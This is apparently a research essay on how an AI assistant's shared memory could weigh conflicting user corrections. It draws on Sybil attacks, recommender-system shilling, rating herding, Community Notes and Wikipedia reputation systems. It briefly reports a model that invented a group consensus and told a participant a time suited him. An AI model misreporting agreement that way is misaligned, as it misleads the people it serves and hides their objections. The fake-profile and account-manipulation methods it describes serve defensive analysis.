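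More answers from people who read the same wiki would only strengthen the error. Checking some of the disputed questions against an outside source, such as the log of past releases, would help. The method also needs many questions that several people have answered, but in a company of 40, most corrections probably concern something only one person has mentioned. Because people's reliability varies by subject, the company would need enough overlapping answers on each subject, such as releases or refunds. The method suits a crowd of workers labeling thousands of pictures better than an office assistant.

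### One person with many accounts

Counting reports is even less safe when one person can pose as several. At 60% reliability, each account has a weight of 0.41, so six accounts are enough to outweigh Ana. Lowering the assumed reliability of unknown accounts to 51% raises the number required to 55, which a simple script could create on a service with free sign-up. Dawid and Skene's method does not prevent this either, because accounts that always agree with one another look reliable.

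A person who submits the same correction from many accounts, so that it seems to come from many users, is carrying out a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analyzed the problem in peer-to-peer networks, which store copies of data on several strangers' computers so that the data survives if one of them loses it. The extra copies give no protection if one attacker runs all of those computers under different names. Douceur proved that a network can't rule this out without a trusted authority that ties each identity to one participant, except under conditions that no large system is likely to meet.

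Two alternatives, vouching and computational tests, don't keep out fake accounts. If an assistant trusts any new account that three trusted accounts vouch for, three cooperating users with trusted accounts can vouch for as many fake ones as they like. If it instead requires each account to complete a resource-intensive task, such as a difficult computation, an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest user can create a hundred accounts. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can also reuse the same computer for each.

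*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the trusted authority generally has to check people by hand or in person, which gets expensive in a large system. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

In a company of 40, each account mostly corresponds to one person, because the company hires people individually and gives each of them a login. When its assistant counts how many people support a correction, it should still treat an employee and any software agents that write notes on her behalf as one source, and it should exclude guests. A public assistant is much less able to tell whether separate accounts belong to separate people, so it shouldn't change what it tells everyone about a fact merely because many accounts have asked it to.

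### When people want different things

This arithmetic doesn't apply if Ben knows that releases go out on Thursday but would prefer Tuesday. Nitzan and Paroush assumed that everyone had the same goal, and Shapley and Grofman treat the accuracy of a group as a separate problem from combining its members' preferences. Ana's weight of 2.20 is more than five times that of a colleague with 60% accuracy, but being more accurate is a poor reason to give her preferences five times as much influence.

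Logicians have studied how software can combine conflicting statements when the result must satisfy a condition, called an integrity constraint. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews this work, including a framework the two published in 2002. Under that framework, the result of any merge must satisfy the constraint. The merging rule must keep all the statements if they are compatible with each other and with the constraint, and it must not favor either source when it merges two.

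Two families of rules meet these requirements but can still disagree. In Konieczny and Pino Pérez's example, four co-owners of a building are considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. The constraint is that building two or more of these will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the increase. The third wants nothing built and no increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park but no increase, which the constraint makes impossible.

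The rules measure how far each outcome is from what each owner would accept by counting the points (pool, court, car park, rent) on which it differs from the nearest outcome acceptable to that owner.

| Outcome | Each of the two who want everything | Owner who wants nothing | Owner who wants court and car park | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all three, rent rises | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
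| Build only the court | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Build nothing | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

A majority rule picks the outcome with the smallest total distance, so the owners build everything. An arbitration rule first minimizes the distance for whichever owner does worst. The court alone and the car park alone tie under this rule, so somebody still has to pick between them. The majority rule leaves the third owner with the opposite of everything he asked for, while under arbitration nobody gets quite what they wanted. Both rules are logically defensible, and the owners would have to decide which is fairer.

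Blending conflicting corrections works better for preferences than for facts. Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that when several doctors recommend different treatments, it seems better to choose one than to mix them. Similarly, if Ana remembers that the directors chose Thursday and Ben remembers Tuesday, the assistant shouldn't record Wednesday as a compromise.

### Who should decide a dispute over values

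Suppose the company is deciding whether its assistant should post reminders about overdue work in a channel everybody reads. Ana is in favor because late work holds up releases. Chloe finds the idea humiliating. Part of the disagreement is factual, and the assistant could look for evidence on whether public reminders get work finished sooner. But if the reminders help a little, Ana and Chloe may still disagree about whether that is worth the embarrassment, and no record of who has been right in the past will settle it.

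The group may not need a single rule. The assistant could remind Chloe privately and remind others in public if they don't mind, which would give Ana most of what she wants. When the same rule has to apply to everyone, whoever has authority over it should decide. If nobody has that authority, the group should agree on a procedure, preferably before anyone knows which side it will favor.

The assistant shouldn't pick that procedure itself, because the choice between adding up preferences and protecting the person who does worst can determine the result, as it did for the co-owners. It can still list the options, point out who is affected, suggest a compromise and run a poll. It should save the decision, its date and who made it, so that it doesn't quietly reverse the decision after a later complaint. But a poll shouldn't make Chloe's own answers longer, even with thirty-nine votes in favor.

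Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, express the problem as a formula in which the assistant chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the users' satisfaction, subject to rules about authority and privacy. Somebody outside the formula has to supply the weights, and Ana and Chloe are arguing about what those should be. A capable assistant might find the fairest outcome for a given set of weights faster than a meeting would, but that wouldn't end their argument.

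### Whether models can apply a rule they are given

Once a company has chosen a rule, the model has to follow it. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on conflicting requests from groups of two to ten users, each with a stated level of authority. In one scenario, a chief executive wants to stop work on a new AI model, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. Current chat formats don't separate multiple users, so the team put all the requests in one message and labeled each with its sender.

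In 304 scenarios, the models had to choose which requests to accept. The score, out of 100, falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, largely because it failed to accept more than half of the requests it should have accepted.

In another 1,298 scenarios, the models had to carry out the requests, and software checked details such as word limits. The instructions were to satisfy everyone where possible and otherwise follow the person with higher authority. Nearly every model did worse when requests conflicted. Accuracy fell from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3.

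Yang and colleagues conclude that conflict between users substantially impairs the models, but one of their controls makes this less certain. They gave four models only the top-ranking user's request from each conflict. If the conflict was causing the errors, accuracy should have risen. It did for Qwen3-30B (60.2% to 71.2%) and GPT-4o mini (49.7% to 55.5%), but it barely changed for GPT-5.2 and fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (73.6% to 66.5%). For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the requests in the conflict scenarios may just have been harder.

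The obvious remedies also had mixed results on these four models. Adding a verified list of names, roles and authority levels, with a written procedure for conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. The other two models showed no clear change. The team tested a second remedy, removing lower-ranking requests before the model could read them, on only two models. It raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.3 points and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 5.2, though that loss could be chance.

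In another test, the person with the most junior job title had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on the titles, while the other three models were unaffected. So if a company puts Ben in charge of the test server, a model might still defer to Ana. All four models are older than the best ones in the study, so a company should run such a test on the model it uses.

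The experiments used requests that arrived together, not notes saved months apart, and the prompt always included the ranking. Yang and colleagues don't recommend a fixed hierarchy for real products. They argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, and that users should be able to contest what the assistant decides.

### When to keep both notes and say so

An assistant doesn't have to settle every conflict immediately. If the evidence is closely balanced, or the person who should decide is away, it can keep both claims and tell people that the claims conflict. This is better than inventing an agreement, which models sometimes do. In one of Yang and colleagues' scheduling tests, a participant called Rupert said he could only manage 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday. Llama 3 70B, an old model, announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 and told Rupert that the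 time worked for him too. If an assistant saved an invented agreement like that one, Rupert's objection would also be missing from later conversations. Even GLM-5.3, the best scheduler in the study, failed in about a fifth of cases.

Yang and colleagues also ran the scheduling task with one organizer, who used everyone's calendars to answer for them. Success rose by 15 to 32 points on all four models they tried. The organizer didn't have to bargain with anyone, so a real dispute would be harder. It may still help to have one person collect the group's views and report the outcome to the assistant.

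Two conflicting claims belong in a single entry. If the assistant saves "Releases go out on Thursday" and "Releases go out on Tuesday" separately, a later search may return only one, and the reader won't know about the disagreement. Margalit and colleagues count unresolved conflicts between memories as a failure, since an agent that retrieves both has no principled way to choose. A combined entry avoids both problems: "Ana remembers Thursday. Ben and two colleagues say Tuesday, all from one wiki page. The directors made the decision, and nobody has asked them yet."

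What the assistant does with such an entry should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose Thursday is 73% likely. If somebody wants a draft agenda, the assistant can write it for Thursday and mention the disagreement, because changing the day later takes a minute. If acting on the wrong day would waste four hours of the team's time, a 27% chance of error means losing about an hour on average, so the assistant should take two minutes to ask one of the directors.

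Unresolved entries burden everyone who reads them, and a memory full of them would be close to useless, so each one should name the person who can settle it and a date for asking. If the directors next meet on Monday, the assistant can put the release day on their agenda and then replace the entry with their answer.

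## What rating and recommender systems show about weighting feedback

Shops and streaming services were combining feedback from strangers long before AI assistants had memories. When someone gives a film five stars, the service may recommend it to people she has never met, just as a saved correction can affect other users. Some people try to change what others see on these services, usually to sell something, and researchers have measured how much influence they can have.

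### How one person's rating changes another's recommendations

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the ratings of people with similar taste. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested two common versions. The user-based version looks for people whose past ratings resemble the user's (her "neighbors") and predicts her rating of a new item from theirs:

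prediction = her average + sum of [similarity × (neighbor's rating − neighbor's average)] / sum of similarities

Subtracting each neighbor's average corrects for people who rate everything highly.

Suppose Chloe's average rating is 3.5 stars, and two neighbors have seen a film that she hasn't. One has a similarity of 0.9 and rated it one star above his average. The other has a similarity of 0.6 and rated it half a star below hers. The adjustment is (0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.4, so the system predicts 3.9 stars. If a third neighbor with a similarity of 1.0 rates the film 1.5 stars above average, the prediction rises to 4.3, even though Chloe has rated nothing new and the third neighbor may be a fake account.

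The item-based version compares films instead of people. It treats two films as similar if people who rated both tended to rate them alike, and it predicts Chloe's rating of a new film from her own ratings of the films most like it. Other people's ratings affect only which films count as similar, so strangers influence her predictions less directly.

### Fake profiles

Lam and Riedl used about a million ratings by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group runs. They added fake users who gave top marks to 22 target films and rated every other film to resemble as many real people as possible. In the cruder attack, the fake users' other ratings clustered around the average for the whole site. In the better-informed attack, they clustered around each film's own average, which MovieLens shows to anyone.

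The table gives the average rise in the predicted rating of the target films, on a scale of one to five stars.

| Fake users | Their other ratings follow | User-based | Item-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | The site's average | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 25 | Each film's average | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 100 | The site's average | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 100 | Each film's average | 1.30 | 0.47 |

One fake user for every 300 real ones was enough to move user-based predictions by a whole star. The effect on what people would see was larger. Each user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 target films before the attack and about 11 after 100 better-informed fake users joined. With the item-based version, the average stayed below one even after the strongest attack.

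The system's average error rose by at most 0.023 stars in any of these attacks. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily have missed them, because the damage was limited to a few films. (These particular fakes would have been easy to catch in another way, since hardly anyone rates 3,404 films.)

The item-based version looked much safer until researchers designed an attack for it. In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues created fake users who gave top marks to well-known horror films and the target film, and the lowest marks to everything else, so that the target looked similar to horror films. Adding ten of these profiles to a system with 943 real users had an unremarkable average effect across all users, but it raised the target film's predicted rating by about 0.6 stars for horror fans, the audience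 a seller of horror films would want to reach.

Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2007), in *An analysis of attack models and algorithm robustness*, likewise concluded that both versions are highly vulnerable to particular attacks, and that hybrid algorithms may hold up better. Williams and colleagues found that predicting from clusters of users, instead of from individual profiles, reduced the effect of the horror attack without making predictions worse. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found that a class of linear algorithms was relatively robust, while nearest-neighbor methods like the two above could be very easy to manipulate. The choice of algorithm clearly matters, but a test against past attacks is weak evidence of how an algorithm will perform against attackers who have studied it.

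The most useful of these results for an assistant's memory may be Lam and Riedl's finding that, with the user-based version, films with few ratings were the easiest to push into people's top 40. Most facts in a company's shared store are like those films, because only one or two people have ever mentioned them. Lam and Riedl suggest starting new items with ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics. A company could do the same by entering its release day and refund period from official documents before anybody starts correcting the assistant.

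### Making raters earn their influence

As systems get better at spotting fake profiles, attackers can make theirs look more ordinary. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method that works without identifying them. Their influence limiter, first published in 2007, lets a rater affect other people's predictions only to the extent that the rater has improved such predictions before.

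The operator first chooses two numbers: *n*, the number of fake identities the system should withstand, and *c*, the total damage it will tolerate from all of them. Damage here means added error in the predictions. For predictions made to Chloe, the method then works like this:

1. Each rater starts with a small allowance of *c*/*n*.
2. When somebody rates an item, the system works out how far that rating would move Chloe's prediction. If the possible harm is more than the rater's balance would cover, it shrinks the move.
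3. If Chloe later rates the item herself, the system checks whether the rater had moved the prediction towards her rating or away from it.
4. It adds the improvement to the rater's balance, or subtracts the damage.

Each rater can do at most *c*/*n* net harm, so *n* identities together can do at most *c*. If *c* is 1 and *n* is 1,000, each new account can add at most 0.001 to the total error before it has to contribute useful ratings. The guarantee depends on some technical assumptions about the attack, but not on how many raters are honest.

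The method also copes fairly well with raters who copy each other. A rater earns credit only for changing a prediction, so one who repeats what the system already predicts earns nothing. If Ben and two colleagues all take an answer from the same wiki page, the second and third can earn less credit than the first.

#### What the protection costs

A new honest rater looks the same as a new fake one, so the limiter also discards good information. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). With *c* at 1, preparing for a million fake identities instead of a thousand only doubles that logarithm, which seems a modest increase in lost information for protection against a thousand times as many fake identities.

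A 2008 proof showed that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(*n*/*c*) from every genuine rater. In the proof, attackers rate at random. Some of them will be right several times in a row by luck, so the system can't reliably tell them from knowledgeable raters until it has seen many ratings, and it must limit the influence of both until then. The result also implies that a system that must withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts has to ignore everyone.

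A company that issues its own logins can choose a small *n* and give each new employee a fairly large starting allowance.

#### Using it for corrections

An assistant could keep a similar balance for each person who corrects it, with separate balances for each subject. Ben would gain influence over answers about the build system each time one of his corrections about it proved right. But the method requires finding out who was right, as happens when Chloe rates the film. The assistant will learn the true release day when the software ships, but it may never learn whether a note about an old customer's preferences was accurate.

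A harder problem is that the limiter caps only a rater's total damage, so a rater who has earned enough credit can still make a large error on a single item. Somebody could make twenty accurate corrections about build commands and then use the credit to change the refund period. This is tolerable for films, where the worst result is that someone watches a film they don't enjoy. A wrong refund period could do more harm than all the accurate corrections did good. Keeping a separate credit balance for each subject helps only if the person hasn't built up credit on refunds too. A good record should therefore never replace the check on whether the person has authority over refunds.

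The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect, and Resnick and Sami list a rating's indirect effects on later predictions as an open problem. This omission is serious for memory, because a saved note keeps affecting answers until somebody removes it.

### How early votes affect later ones

Even honest raters can mislead each other if they see earlier ratings. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in 2013 on a news site where readers vote on comments. From a pool of 101,281 comments, they randomly chose some to raise or lower in rating, so they could attribute later differences between the groups to the change. According to MIT News, raising a comment's rating made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate it favorably, and the raised comments ended up with average ratings 25% higher. Lowering a comment's rating attracted some more negative votes, but positive votes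 from other readers outweighed them.

Later experiments on Reddit did not find that crowds generally corrected unfair criticism. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast one random vote on each of tens of thousands of posts and comments, checked the scores four days later, and subtracted their own vote.

| Where | After a false positive | After a false negative |
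|---|---|---|
| News site comments, 2013 | 25% higher | Readers corrected it |
| Reddit posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | No clear change | 37% lower |

Part of the difference may come from how the sites order comments. Reddit ranks them by score and by default shows only the top 200, so one early down-vote can move a comment where few people will see it. The 2013 site ordered comments by time. The Reddit figures therefore probably mix two effects, people following the vote and people never seeing the comment. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) tries to correct for both, and notes that earlier methods couldn't separate them. But ranking doesn't explain why up-votes failed to help Reddit comments.

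*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), a report on the Reddit posts, estimates that only 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they view. When few people give feedback, the first vote has more influence, and it is hard to tell whether the people who didn't vote agree.

#### When more ratings fix the problem

One might hope that enough later ratings would wash out the early ones. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, worked out when this happens in a mathematical model. Each person has a private opinion *r* and sees the current average *x*. The rating she gives is a mixture of the two:

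rating = λ*x* + (1 − λ)*r*

Here λ measures how easily the average sways her, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If λ is unrelated to people's opinions of the item, the average eventually settles at the mean of their private opinions, and an early attack has no lasting effect.

But suppose half of a film's viewers privately think it deserves five stars and half think it deserves one. When they rate it, the fans ignore the displayed average, and the critics move their ratings halfway towards it. The true mean is 3 stars, but the displayed average settles at about 3.67. The fans then still give 5 and the critics give 2.33, so collecting more ratings won't bring the average closer to 3.

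The model can behave even worse if people's willingness to follow the average also depends on what the average is. An item can then have two stable averages far apart, and a few early raters may determine which one it reaches. Kontalexi and colleagues show that this can't happen if people give the average less weight the further it is from their own opinion. The model doesn't show how real people behave, and the researchers call for experiments.

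An assistant can avoid much of this by collecting opinions before it reveals any. If it wants to check the release day with Chloe, "Which day do releases go out?" is a better question than "Ana says Thursday, is that right?"

### What YouTube's feedback buttons do

Some feedback is like a personal note and is supposed to change recommendations only for the person who gives it. The service still has to work out what that person meant. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested how well YouTube does this. For *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop recommending" button to videos. In one group, pressing the button sent YouTube the message "Don't recommend channel" (Mozilla, *Quantitative study*). The extension recorded what YouTube recommended next.

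YouTube's "Dislike" button prevented only 12% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" only 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%, Screen Rant reported.

YouTube objected that the study had misunderstood the buttons. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*, the company said the controls apply to a particular video or channel and aren't meant to block a whole topic. That may describe the design fairly, but it doesn't help a user who clicked "Not interested" because she was tired of the topic.

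A later test found a much larger effect. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had simulated users watch many videos on one topic and then try to get rid of it by using a single control repeatedly. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations on average. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. After that initial viewing, the simulated users only rejected one topic, while Mozilla's volunteers were presumably using YouTube as they normally would. YouTube may also have changed its system between the tests.

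Persistence helps only if people know the feedback control exists. Liu and colleagues also ran a survey and found that 44% of participants didn't know about the "Not interested" button. Those who did rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5.

A click is a weak signal because it doesn't show how broadly the user meant it to apply. A thumbs-down on an assistant's answer, which companies may also use to train models, has the same problem. But an assistant can ask the user what she meant, whereas YouTube users have to infer from the next few days of recommendations whether their click had any effect.

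### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, uses ratings to decide which corrections everybody sees. Volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context, other volunteers rate the notes for helpfulness, and X shows a note publicly only if it scores well enough. A simple majority would let whichever political camp had more volunteers publish its own notes and bury the other side's. The scoring method instead looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. It does this by trying to explain every rating with one equation:

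predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings. The second, *i*ᵤ, is how generous this rater generally is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, by the note's slant, *f*ₙ. It is positive when the two match and negative when they clash, so it accounts for people liking notes that suit their side. The remaining approval goes into *i*ₙ, the note's own helpfulness, which X uses to decide whether to show the note.

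The software infers each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It searches for the values that best reproduce those ratings, so it assigns similar viewpoints to people who tend to rate the same notes the same way.

In a simplified example, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Every rater is equally generous, μ is 0.5, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Each of these notes has 100 ratings.

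| | "Helpful" from camp +1 | "Helpful" from camp −1 | Overall | Slant *f*ₙ | Helpfulness *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second note | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0 | 0.4 |

For the first note, the equation predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 from one camp and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 from the other, which matches the actual votes. Slant explains all of the note's approval, so its helpfulness is zero. The second note has the same share of approval, but slant explains none of it. The real system also pulls its estimates towards zero, which makes it hard for a note with only a few ratings to score well.

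Requiring agreement from both camps helps keep one large group from outvoting everyone else, but it has predictable weaknesses. A note doesn't appear until enough people from both camps have rated it, and by then many readers may have seen the post without it. An accurate note may never appear if one camp rejects the facts. A note can also pass easily if it repeats a mistake that both camps share. For example, plenty of people on the left and the right believe that antibiotics cure colds, so a note saying so could score well with both.

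The method also has to infer viewpoints from behavior, which makes it open to manipulation. A group willing to wait could run two sets of accounts, have each set rate like one of the camps for a while, and then have both approve the same note. That would take more work than casting a hundred identical votes. Blocking a note is easier, because a camp only needs to keep rating it unhelpful.

In a shared memory store, agreement between groups that usually disagree would be most useful for conventions that affect everybody. If the developers and the sales staff usually want the assistant to behave differently, a rule that both like is a better candidate for the store than one that wins because there are more developers.

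For facts, an equation like this one can at least expose a split. In the earlier example of five people, three relied on an old wiki, and Dawid and Skene's method rated them as the most accurate. With enough ratings, this equation would put the wiki readers in one camp and Ana and her colleague in the other, and give neither camp's answers a high score. The assistant would then have a reason to check the wiki's date instead of trusting the majority. But forty people are unlikely to produce enough ratings, and someone who already suspects the wiki can just look at it.

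### From ratings to saved sentences

All these systems dilute each rating among many others, a protection that a text memory lacks. If a film has 100 ratings that average 3 stars, one dishonest five-star rating raises the average to 3.02. Lam and Riedl needed 25 fake users to move predictions by a star. If Ben's "Releases go out on Tuesday" becomes a shared note, one message can change everybody's answer from Thursday to Tuesday. Requiring 25 people to report the release day before the assistant saves it would restore the dilution, but in most offices the note would then never be written.

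Errors also do less harm when the feedback is about taste. Two people can rate the same film differently without either being wrong, so the average of their ratings is a reasonable guess at what a third person would give it. Averaging is no use when two people disagree about a fact, such as the day of a release.

Collaborative filtering therefore transfers best to preferences. If most of the company's developers have asked for short answers, the assistant could start a new developer with short answers too, tell her so, and switch as soon as she asks for more detail. Her colleagues' requests then set only a default, and she can correct a wrong guess in one sentence. The assistant should save this preference as a guess, not as something she said.

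For factual corrections, a record of who has been right can help decide what to check first. If 30 unverified corrections are waiting and someone has time to check five, it makes sense to start with those that would affect the most people and come from employees whose earlier corrections on the subject proved correct. Ben's comments on the payment provider would soon reach the top of that list, and a mistaken ranking would only delay a check.

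## What Wikipedia shows about open correction

On Wikipedia, one person can change a sentence that everybody reads, just as Ben can with a shared note. Wikipedia relies on other people to notice and undo bad changes, rather than averaging different people's versions. Researchers have measured how well this works and what happens when a similar site restricts who can contribute.

### How editors correct a page

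Anyone can correct a mistake in most Wikipedia articles by clicking "edit", changing the text and publishing it at once. The software keeps every version of the article, along with who saved it and when. Other editors can compare two versions and restore the earlier one, which they call reverting. They find new changes through a public list of recent edits to the whole site and through watchlists, which show editors the latest changes to articles they follow.

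Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, describe the reasoning behind open correction. If careful, well-meaning users outnumber the rest, good content should prevail, because undoing a bad edit is easy. This is true of obvious damage, since an editor can remove with a click or two what a vandal had to type. But someone can alter the date of a battle by changing one character, and the next editor may need to find a book to catch the error.

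The preferred procedure for a disputed edit on Wikipedia is "bold, revert, discuss". One editor makes the change, another undoes it, and they discuss it on the article's talk page before either tries again. The talk page stays with the article, so later editors can see why the article reads as it does.

Some Wikipedia pages attract too many disruptive edits to stay open to everyone. On the English edition, administrators can protect a page so that only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits can change it. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and the strictest admits only administrators. Administrators can also block an account that keeps doing damage. These measures usually restrict people only on one page or after they have misbehaved.

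Wikipedia editors usually check the claim and pay little attention to who made it. They expect a published source for anything readers might dispute, so a professor's unsourced statement is as open to removal as a teenager's. The rule is strictest for statements about living people. According to Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, policy requires editors to remove contentious material without a good source "immediately and without waiting for discussion". Under such a rule, Chloe's remark that Ben misses deadlines couldn't stay in the company's shared store, though she could keep it in her own.

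A company can't copy the sourcing rule exactly, because Wikipedia doesn't accept an editor's own knowledge as a source. If Ana moves the release to Thursday, there may be no document to cite, so the note would have to link to her message as its source.

### How much damage readers see

Even when editors repair a damaged page quickly, thousands of people may already have read it. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) therefore estimated how many times people viewed each damaged version. It covered the English edition from September 2002 to October 2006 and identified damage from reverts whose comments mentioned vandalism or came from repair tools.

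About 5% of saved versions were damaged, but only 0.37% of article views showed damage, since most of those versions were soon replaced. Editors repaired 42% of the 2.1 million incidents within an estimated one view, but 11% lasted more than 100 views, and 1,260 incidents lasted more than 10,000.

These figures are rough. In a sample that three people judged by hand, the automatic method found 62% of the damaged versions, and 77% of the versions it flagged were damaged. It also counted damage as good text if nobody had repaired it by the end of the period, so the true share of damaged views was probably higher.

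Readers don't necessarily repair the damage they see. In the worst single case, somebody deleted the whole text of the article "Message" in January 2006. It stayed empty for 35 hours and about 120,000 views, even though anyone could see the problem. People viewed the article often but edited it only about once every 19 days, and Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between views and edits across the site. Repairs can also be incomplete. After a vandal replaced the introduction to an article about the actor Daniel Baldwin, another editor removed the false text the next day but didn't restore the original. Somebody restored it about three months later, after five more versions of the article.

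Since then, software has become much faster at catching obvious damage. Halfaker and colleagues report that by 2012, a program called ClueBot NG was rejecting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, with a median delay of five seconds. But it could catch only the most blatant cases.

An assistant's bad notes will rarely be blatant. In Priedhorsky and colleagues' sample of 308 damage incidents, 53% included nonsense, 28% something offensive and 20% misinformation, with some overlap. The three judges had trouble recognizing misinformation. At least one of them saw it in 126 incidents, but all three agreed on only 28. A false note such as "Releases go out on Tuesday" would be similarly hard to recognize because it looks ordinary, and only someone who knows about releases would question it.

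Language models make the problem worse because they produce plausible text faster than anyone can check it. In August 2025, the English edition began letting administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that a model wrote it and no person reviewed it, such as references to works that don't exist. The rule restores some of the advantage reviewers used to have, since an administrator no longer has to refute such a page sentence by sentence. An assistant's memory has the same imbalance between writing and checking, because a model writes most of the notes.

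### Standing that comes from lasting text

Version histories also show whose edits tend to last. Adler and de Alfaro used this to calculate a reputation for each author without asking anyone for ratings. An author gains reputation when later editors keep her work and loses it when they undo her work. An editor who wanted to damage a rival's reputation would have to revert the rival's edits, and would lose reputation himself if others restored them.

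Everyone starts at 0.1, and scores can range from 0 to 22,026. Whenever somebody else edits the article, the system awards the original author credit for the words that remain:

text credit = 7.85 × share of words kept × (words added)^0.6 × ln(1 + *R*)

Here *R* is the later editor's reputation, so a respected editor's decision to leave the text alone counts for more. Longer contributions earn more credit, but the exponent makes credit grow more slowly than length.

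A second formula covers rearranging and deleting as well as adding. Let *s* be the size of the edit, *a* the distance from the version before it to the later version, and *b* the distance from the edited version to the later one, all roughly in words:

edit credit = 5.23 × [(2.2*a* − *b*) / *s*] × *s*^0.6 × ln(1 + *R*)

If later editors have moved the article back towards its old state, the bracketed term is negative and the system multiplies the result by 19.09. The text rule uses up to ten later versions, and the edit rule uses three.

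Suppose Ben adds 100 words, and the next editor either keeps them all and makes a tiny change elsewhere, or removes them all. Adding the two credits gives the change in Ben's reputation:

| What the next editor does | Next editor is new (*R* = 0.1) | Next editor has some standing (*R* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 100 words | +29 | +1,416 |
| Removes all 100 words | −151 | −7,306 |

A complete removal lowers Ben's score by about five times as much as a complete acceptance raises it. If he is new, he has almost nothing to lose, because his score can't fall below zero.

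Adler and de Alfaro chose the constants using Italian Wikipedia, then tested them on French Wikipedia, which had 4.8 million versions. They weighted each edit by its size. Among editors with accounts, 5.7% of edits were short-lived, meaning that later editors soon undid most of the change. For authors in the bottom fifth of the reputation scale, the share was 23.9%. Past survival therefore predicts future survival, though low-reputation authors made only 32% of the short-lived edits.

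An edit can also disappear for innocent reasons, for instance because the news has changed. Seven volunteers rated edits to the Italian Wikipedia and judged 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad, but only 16% of those by other authors.

Ranking authors by number of edits, a much simpler measure, worked nearly as well. On the French Wikipedia, 21.6% of the lowest group's edits were short-lived. The researchers argue that this measure would stop working if it had consequences for authors, because people would make lots of pointless edits to raise their totals. That seems likely, but the researchers also tested their own measure on authors who didn't know about it.

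The formulas also have a loophole. The bottom fifth of the logarithmic scale ends at a score of about 6.4. One person with two new accounts could add 100 words from the first and fix a comma from the second. The first account would gain 29 points, enough to lift it out of the bottom fifth until somebody removed the words. Because anyone can open a new account, the system also has to start newcomers as low as proven offenders.

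How long a note survives in an assistant's memory would be a poor guide to its reliability unless the right people had seen it. On Wikipedia, a later editor has at least opened the article, though she may have looked at only one paragraph. A note about refunds could stay in memory for a year without anyone reading it, so the assistant should count survival in the author's favor only when someone who knows about refunds has looked at the note and left it unchanged.

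### Holding edits for review

A site can check edits before they appear instead of removing bad ones afterward. Several Wikipedia editions use software called FlaggedRevs, which publishes trusted editors' changes immediately and puts everyone else's in a queue. Until a reviewer approves a change, ordinary readers see the last approved version. The German edition automatically gives editors trusted status after 300 edits, if at least 30 include a comment.

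*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) examined 17 Wikipedia editions for a year before and a year after each adopted the system. The study estimated whether activity jumped or changed direction at adoption. Because the editions differ greatly in size, it measured changes in standard deviations of each edition's monthly figures.

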